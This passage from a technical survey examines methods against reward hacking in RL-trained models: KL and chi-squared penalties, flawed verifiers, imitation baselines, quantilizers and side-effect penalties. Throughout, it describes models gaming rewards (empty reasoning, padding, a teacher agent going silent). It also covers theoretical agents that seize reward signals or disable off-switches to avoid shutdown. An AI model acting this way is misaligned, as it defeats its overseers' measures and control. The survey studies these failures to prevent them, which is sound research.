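In the odd-response example, a large enough β solves the problem. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that for some reward errors, no bound on the KL divergence is tight enough. Whether a tight enough bound exists depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function of *t*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

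The proof constructs a policy by raising the probability of scores above a threshold *t* to 10/*t* and scaling down the probability of all other scores to compensate. Because the scores made more likely all exceed *t*, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the starting model when that model's score exceeds *t* with probability e⁻ᵗ (an exponential tail) or 1/*t*³ (a power law).

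| Threshold *t* | New share of answers above *t* | KL, exponential tail | KL, power law | Chi-squared, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 |

With the exponential tail, the change produces a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold, and any policy that raises the average score by 10 has a KL divergence of at least about 7.6. With the power law, the KL divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The policy in the last row answers just like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so its true quality is about the same, yet its average score is at least 10 higher. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist for language models, where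 the score depends only on the finished text.

The last column shows that a chi-squared penalty does not have this weakness here. The inequality behind the correlated-proxy bound limits a policy's gain in average score to the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A large gain with near-zero divergence is therefore impossible unless the scores have infinite variance.

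The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which might still improve true quality. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Once the average score is high, a model can raise it further by making its occasional hacks more extreme, which adds little divergence. The model can then stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers decline.

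For light-tailed errors, they prove a reassuring result. If the error is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. The independence assumption is essential. They consider a case where true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when true quality lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Among answers with extremely high scores, nearly all then owe their score to the error, so true quality stays in that range. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because higher quality within the range still helps, but either way it stops growing.)

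To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, for a sequence that the chat model would write with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Raising that probability to 1% would create a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and increase the average score by only 0.026. The same divergence would be enough to always give a response that scores in the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's responses.

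This is decent evidence that these two models do not have the extreme errors described in the theorem, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. It also leaves over-optimization unexplained, because in theory over-optimization should not occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors probably do depend on quality, for example because answers that exploit the reward model tend to be worse. They add that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

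### Penalizing unsupported answers

Dai and colleagues use the reward model's training data, rather than the starting model, as the baseline. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training answers, and these predictions serve as the behavior policy. A token has support if its predicted probability is above zero. During reinforcement learning, the method gives any token without support the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged. If the value estimates are exact, each update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

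They tested this with proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter language model. With all three proxies, the gold reward under the new method kept rising and ended higher than under the other methods, which included a KL penalty, a cap on the reward and ensembles of four reward models. Most of the other methods over-optimized. The new method also stayed reliable at KL divergences where the KL penalty failed at every strength they tried.

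The results support Dai and colleagues' main point, that distance from the starting model is a poor substitute for knowing where the reward model is accurate. But the method relies entirely on the reward model for any supported answer. If people consistently overrate confident but false answers, those answers are well supported and the method does not correct the error. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers at all. Neural networks also give every token some positive probability, so applying the definition of support in practice requires a cutoff.

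### Making the reward itself pessimistic

If the reward model is already pessimistic, the penalty may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues, whose adjusted reward model improved the selection of summaries, also used it for reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. The starting model's summaries beat human-written ones 25.6% of the time. After training, the results were:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
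|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one, and the resulting model was good despite being very far from the starting model. Distance is therefore not harmful in itself, and a KL penalty rules out some good policies along with the bad ones.

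On summaries, though, the pessimistic reward without a penalty was only 0.6 points better than the usual method. The advantage was larger in a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was available. The pessimistic reward scored 98.3 on this task, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The language models had only a billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the approach works at larger scales.

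### Changing the divergence

With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy's ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one grows linearly with the score, instead of exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. On the prompt where a KL penalty with β = 1 raised a good answer from 0.1 to 0.23, a chi-squared penalty with a weight of about 0.34 does the same. With these matched weights, the odd response that scores 10 by mistake reaches a probability of 0.96 under the KL penalty and 0.016 under the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty does better here because the starting model rarely gives that response. An equally overrated answer that the starting model gives often would still become dominant.

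Preference learning can use this penalty without a separate reward model. The formula for π\* expresses each score in terms of the trained model's own probabilities, and the unknown *Z* cancels in the difference between two answers' scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer can therefore substitute β log(π/π₀) for the score in the Bradley–Terry model and fit the language model directly to people's choices. Huang and colleagues proposed a chi-squared version, χPO, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024).

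In Xu and colleagues' tests, χPO's summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO. On movie reviews, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. Xu and colleagues had to write their own implementation of χPO, so it may be capable of better results. These results, and the small gain Laidlaw and colleagues found from a chi-squared penalty in RLHF, suggest that the large theoretical advantage has so far made little difference to average performance. The advantage may also not show up in average performance on ordinary prompts, since the theory is about rare answers with very large errors.

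### Penalties that depend on the reward's reliability

Other researchers try to penalize departures only where the reward is likely to be wrong. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, applies a strong KL penalty only to samples with high reward uncertainty and updates the reference model as training proceeds. The method learned as fast as training without a penalty and did better on quality measures not used in training. But if each new reference has already drifted a little toward a reward hack, the penalty no longer pulls the model back to where it started.

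In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't use a reference model. They argue that hacks are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer changes the score a lot. Their method penalizes the size of the training gradient to steer the model toward flatter regions. In one experiment, they trained a small model on school math with rewards from an AI judge. The gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed, and the gradient penalty prevented both. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, but acknowledge that it may not help when the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

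### Why training for reasoning often drops the penalty

Much recent training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces learned rewards with automatic checks, such as whether a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), originally included a KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1.

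*DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. To avoid reward hacking, it also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, and give slower training under a penalty as a reason. *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) describes training with "little or no KL term" as common. This evidence comes mostly from open models and academic work, so it does not show what companies do with their closed models.

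Some researchers still keep a very weak penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. A coefficient that small cannot do much against reward hacking, because in the formula for the best policy, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The penalty probably helped by steadying the updates. The model still learned to cheat by leaving its reasoning section empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with extra empty sections.

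### What a flawed check rewards

Dropping the penalty makes sense if the check is right, because the proxy and the true reward then agree. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the formula for π\* shows that a penalty would preserve the starting model's odds between accepted answers, since they all get the same reward. Suppose the starting model answers correctly 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that passes the check (a hack) 1% of the time, and fails the check otherwise. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to accepted answers, which is about 95% correct and 5% hacks. With no penalty, a policy that always hacks gets the same reward as one that is always correct, so the outcome depends on how training goes.

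Even this limited protection depends on the starting model. On a harder problem, where that model answers correctly 0.1% of the time and fools the check 1% of the time, 91% of the best policy's answers are hacks.

Real training does not reach this ideal solution, partly because one set of parameters serves all prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* studied how this affects wrong answers that are accepted. Models hacked more when the same hack worked on more prompts. This held in three training setups and at every learning rate for which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Every prompt reinforces a hack that works everywhere, while a correct answer to one problem may not help with the next.

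It is less clear whether a stronger penalty would prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default in their experiments with AI judges, because adding one did not improve results. Reward hacking was similar at all the coefficients they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, which they consider consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. This result appears to conflict with the drop from 40.2% to 7.2% that Xu and colleagues saw without a penalty.

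The strength of the penalties may explain the difference. GRPO scales each answer's reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for answers to the same prompt. Even with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ideal solution would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000 if its reward were one standard deviation higher. Xu and colleagues' penalty kept the model within a KL divergence of 9.2, compared with 192.6 without it. A penalty can probably prevent a good deal of hacking if it is strong enough to keep the model close, but developers of reasoning models want to avoid this restriction.

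Flawed checks cause damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built tasks where the exact reward was known, then trained models on deliberately degraded checks. In every repetition, training on one overly lenient check led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A second lenient check led to even more hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes how average reward can rise while correctness falls, and proposes using audits to correct the updates. In simple simulated decision problems, these corrections reduced hacks and increased correctness.

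Human examples can also counteract a flawed reward. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), increasing the KL penalty kept outputs more similar to human ones but limited the gains in reward, and removing it did the opposite. The paper's method, VARL, instead adds a reward from a discriminator trained to tell human demonstrations from the model's outputs. On a coding task with a reward that the model could game, VARL solved nearly as many problems as training on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. The paper's explanation is that once hacking becomes common in the model's outputs, the discriminator learns to associate it with the model and gives those outputs a lower reward. This explanation requires hacks to be much rarer in the demonstrations than in the model's outputs.

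## Staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted person

Before reinforcement learning, a language model is a prediction of what people would write. If a developer treats those people as the safe baseline, a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a prediction of that baseline, not to the baseline itself. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a capable agent could stay close to such an imitation of people while doing things those people would never do. They assume that the people avoid certain bad outcomes, but not that they are trustworthy in every respect.

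### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coin. Suppose a person can choose heads or tails at each step, and never chooses heads. A limited number of observed choices can't establish this with certainty, so an imitator may still give heads some probability. For example, the imitator in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) adds one to the count of every action, so after 98 tails it gives heads a probability of 1/100.

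An agent identical to this imitator has zero KL divergence from it and chooses heads 1% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite because the person never chooses heads.

Training the imitator better does not close this gap. Safety depends on KL(agent, person), which averages over what the agent does, but imitation training makes the person's actual choices likely, which reduces KL(person, imitator). That divergence averages over what the person does, so heads hardly affects it, and in the example it is already only 0.01.

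The gap is wider in unfamiliar states. Where the imitator has no data, the same counting rule gives heads a probability of one half. An agent that always chooses heads then has a divergence of only 0.69 from the imitator, compared with 4.6 in the familiar state. (The neural-network clones that Rudner and colleagues studied had the opposite fault and were most confident where they had the least data.)

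### Simple behavior in unprecedented situations

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could predict the person's actions. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward programs that predict well. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction.

For any program that predicts the person well, we can write a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If this takes 100 extra bits of code, the twin starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data about the person changes that ratio before then. Every program has such a twin, so when the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking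 policy at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its total weight.

An agent that follows this policy makes any sequence of actions at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the imitator does. Its KL divergence is therefore at most log(2¹⁰⁰), or about 69. This covers the rest of the agent's life, whether that is a thousand actions or a billion. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it, which makes the bound looser but still true.)

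The extra code consists of a fixed part for the search, plus the shortest programs that compute the reward, recognize the event and specify how good a policy the search must find. A reward that is very hard to earn can still take little code to state, as with "add up the reward signal". The agent can also save its whole divergence budget until a simple unprecedented event occurs, because imitating uses none of it.

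This theorem implies a disaster only under several further assumptions. Near-maximal reward has to be harmful, for example because the agent can secure it permanently only by taking control of the reward signal. The agent also has to be clever enough to find such a strategy and able to wait without losing much reward. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. However, a perfect optimizer whose budget exceeded the bound would earn at least as much reward as that policy.

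The imitator also has to resemble the ideal one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning has this problem, increasingly careful machine learning systems may have it too. This is a reason for concern, but the theorem doesn't quantify the problem for an actual neural network.

### Why more data barely helps

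More demonstrations help only slightly, because they use up the supply of simple new events very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that the arrival of a particular time step is always unprecedented. Specifying an arbitrary step among the first billion takes about 30 bits, and among the first trillion about 40. A thousand times as much experience therefore raises the divergence the agent needs by only about 10 bits, or 7 nats. Round numbers take even fewer bits to specify, though the agent may have to wait longer for one. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

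Changing the divergence does not obviously help. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, fails even if the base policy matches the person exactly. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward plan, whether or not the person would ever follow it. A chi-squared penalty is far larger for the switch to the reward-seeking policy, but over a long life it is also far larger for harmless changes. If harmless changes to a thousand independent decisions each have a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, their combined divergence is about 10⁴¹, more than the 10³⁰ or so that the switch could produce.

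### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the open model Mixtral played the student. The agent was rewarded for positive replies from the student, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the penalty compared the teacher's text with what Mixtral would have written in that role.

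A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either it stopped affecting the agent's behavior once the agent found a high-reward strategy, or it prevented learning altogether. They therefore built a policy whose total KL divergence could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per conversation of 256 tokens. They trained four agents with the 10-nat limit and three with the 20-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

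With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few turns. Once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher pursued the same strategy with moderate success.

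GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89%. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were nonetheless about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

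With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Their view is a guess about the data, and web text may contain blank templates that look like silent conversations.

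Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment supports most, but not all, of the argument. The imitator gave some probability to simple behavior that people would not show, in this case silence, and the agent exploited this. The agent became a worse teacher, but the result was not catastrophic. Silence is simple in itself, however, whereas the theorem concerns behavior that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward. They add that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly.

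### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the base policy with a more cautious imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that keeps a posterior over models of the person and uses only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the person to act with the remaining probability.

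Suppose there are two equally likely leading models and three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent that always takes the third action has a divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, from the average. Its divergence from the cautious imitator is infinite, because one leading model assigns zero probability to the person taking that action.

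The guarantee holds because the cautious imitator gives each action the minimum probability that any leading model assigns it. If the true model of the person is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A smaller probability in the denominator makes the log-ratio larger, so KL(agent, imitator) is at least KL(agent, person). Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading set is at most α divided by its prior weight.

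Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time. They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any run.

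The theoretical limits are far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula bounds the sum of cubes in the restaurant example at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A related theorem limits the imitator's probability of causing any event that would be rare if the person always acted. The limit is zero for an event the person could never cause, but for other events in this example it is below 1 only if the event's probability under the person is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). So the theorems establish that the imitator eventually learns and that it avoids what the person would never do, but they give no useful estimate for accidents that are merely rare.

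Adding an optimizer to the imitator could also increase the rate of requests, since a reward-seeking agent may enter unfamiliar situations more often than an imitator would. When the leading models disagree too much, there may be no policy with a small divergence, so the designer has to let the agent stop or ask.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, because it may omit a plausible model of the person. The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the candidates, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the usual version of this assumption impractical. To choose α, a designer also has to estimate the true model's prior weight. Small errors can be serious even without an optimizer. *The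 Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems, a simple imitator's error when acting is exponentially larger than its training error.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit on optimization, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10%, weighted by each action's probability under the base distribution.

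This makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c*(*a*) is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = sum of P(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × (expected cost under the base distribution)

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

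A KL limit allows much larger increases in the probability of individual actions than a quantilizer does. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 from its base distribution. With the same KL budget, a KL-limited agent could take a one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time, while the quantilizer would take it at most 0.01% of the time. Quantilizing over whole lives would leave the reward-seeking twin's share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ negligible. But the guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If an imitator chooses heads 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose heads every time, even though the person never would.

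Quantilizing each decision separately weakens the limit quickly. After 15 decisions with *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can be 10³⁰ times as likely as it was without quantilizing, which removes nearly all of the protection in the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ example. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, though only for problems with finitely many states.

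Whether quantilization is the best choice depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes the demonstrators' hidden losses average at most *k*. If the proxy can overstate an action's value but never understate it, a quantilizer is guaranteed at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. Suppose *k* is 1 and the average proxy reward is 10 for all demonstrations, 12.5 for the best half and 15 for the best tenth. The guarantees are 9 for imitation, 10.5 for *q* = 0.5 and 5 for *q* = 0.1, so mild selection gives the best guarantee.

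If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because the demonstrators' hidden gains may offset their hidden losses, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while discarding the gains. *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited gains and losses the appropriate assumption for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions have complex downstream effects.

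Carey compared quantilizers, imitators and reward maximizers on three games with flawed proxies. In a version of the hopper task, for example, the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopper task, with *q* = 0.01. In *Video Pinball*, the only game with a theoretical guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. This may be partly because there were only 380 demonstrations for that game, so the quantilizer that imitated the best quarter had just 95 to learn from.

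*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes a similar agent that chooses at random among states with high observed reward. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 but 5 of them have a true reward of 0, the agent still averages a true reward of at least 0.855, whereas a maximizer might stay in one of the 5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from, and warns that lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI had suggested that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if this would be bizarre under the base distribution. That helps only if such handoffs are rare under the base distribution, which is harder to ensure when the people being imitated build new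 AI systems as part of their ordinary work.

### What staying close gives up

One objection to all these methods is that they fail when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. Another disagreed, arguing that a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. The second view seems right for tasks whose results are easy to check, but it assumes that the steps do no hidden harm.

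*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the same trade-off for a quantilizer based on a model of human writing. A single sample from a description of a good person's actions is very unlikely to lead to a takeover or to solve quantum chemistry. Taking more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue for the cautious end of this range, where an advanced imitator acts without an added reward maximizer. Cohen and colleagues accept that their own remedy limits performance, and aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" but not catastrophic.

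Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the text looks normal, since a conversation can be strange as a whole even when each token looks normal. Nobody in the discussion tested this. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model let them drop the KL penalty, but it still depends on a learned imitation of the dataset's answers, though only while the developers are adjusting the reward.

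## Penalties for side effects compared with penalties for novelty

The methods described so far keep an agent near familiar outcomes from training, a dataset or a trusted person. Other methods penalize side effects, meaning unnecessary changes to the agent's surroundings. Both approaches would discourage a robot from smashing a vase that its designer never thought about. But a side-effect penalty usually measures what the agent has changed compared with a default, such as doing nothing. It therefore applies to damage even if that damage was routine in training, but not to unfamiliar behavior that has no lasting effect.

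The argument for penalizing side effects is that the world is already arranged fairly well. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. A designer can say what a robot should achieve but can't list everything it should leave alone.

### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

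task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline state could be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The distance *d*, called relative reachability, is the average over all possible states *s* of

max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. It is the expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps on the best route. With γ = 1, it is the probability of ever reaching *s*. The agent receives a penalty for every state it has made harder to reach and no credit for states it has made easier to reach.

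Suppose a robot in a grid with two rows and three columns must get from the top-left cell to the top-right cell, and a vase stands in the cell between them. Going straight takes two moves and breaks the vase, while a detour along the bottom row takes four. There are 11 possible states, five with the vase intact (the robot can't enter the vase's cell without breaking it) and six with it broken. With γ = 1, the robot can reach all 11 at the start but only six after breaking the vase, so the penalty for breaking it is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has no penalty. If each move lowers the reward by 0.1 and the penalty applies once, the robot takes the detour when β exceeds 0.44.

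An older measure considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Every irreversible act then gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette gets no further penalty for burning down the kitchen. Relative reachability distinguishes small changes from large ones, but not very well if all states count equally. Ignoring the robot's position, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, and just under 1 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could correct this.

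Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary rewards in addition to its task. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest discounted return the agent could still expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

λ × (sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|) / (sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing))

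In the same grid, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step with the vase intact, another gives 1 for each step with it broken, and γ = 0.99. If the robot waits, it can still get 100 from the first or 98 from the second. If it breaks the vase, these become 1 and 99. Dividing the total change of 100 by the 198 available after waiting gives a penalty of about 0.5λ. Each step of the detour changes only how soon the robot could break the vase, and the penalty for the whole detour is 0.02λ. With γ = 0.9, it would be 0.18λ. Turner and colleagues likewise found that a low discount factor leads to large penalties for ordinary movement.

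The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one gridworld five were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so preserving its ability to achieve random goals often preserves its ability to achieve the right one.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability. Suppose an agent will soon be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

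### Three baselines and their bad incentives

Both measures need a baseline, and each common choice has a characteristic problem.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that others make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
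| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to prevent delayed harm from an earlier action | It goes shopping and leaves the door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

The vase on the belt would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Once the agent rescues it, the intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline, and the penalty continues until the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes the agent only once, when it acts, so the agent has nothing to gain from reversing the rescue.

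The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so by the time it lands, breaking is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start, and compare them. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch changes the auxiliary value by only 1 without the simulation, because an agent that waits could still disable it one step later. With the simulation, the comparison is with an actual shutdown, and the change is 250.

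Even the simulation fails in the door example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it will do nothing afterwards, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done so that it doesn't undo its work.

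In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that rewarding the agent continually would give it a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that no existing baseline encourages the agent to close the door without also encouraging it to put the vase back. They suggest using a causal model to distinguish the purpose of the task, such as keeping the vase intact, from steps along the way, such as opening the door. This would work only for tasks with a clear goal state.

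### Experiments in small and large worlds

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet that was moving toward a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
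| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

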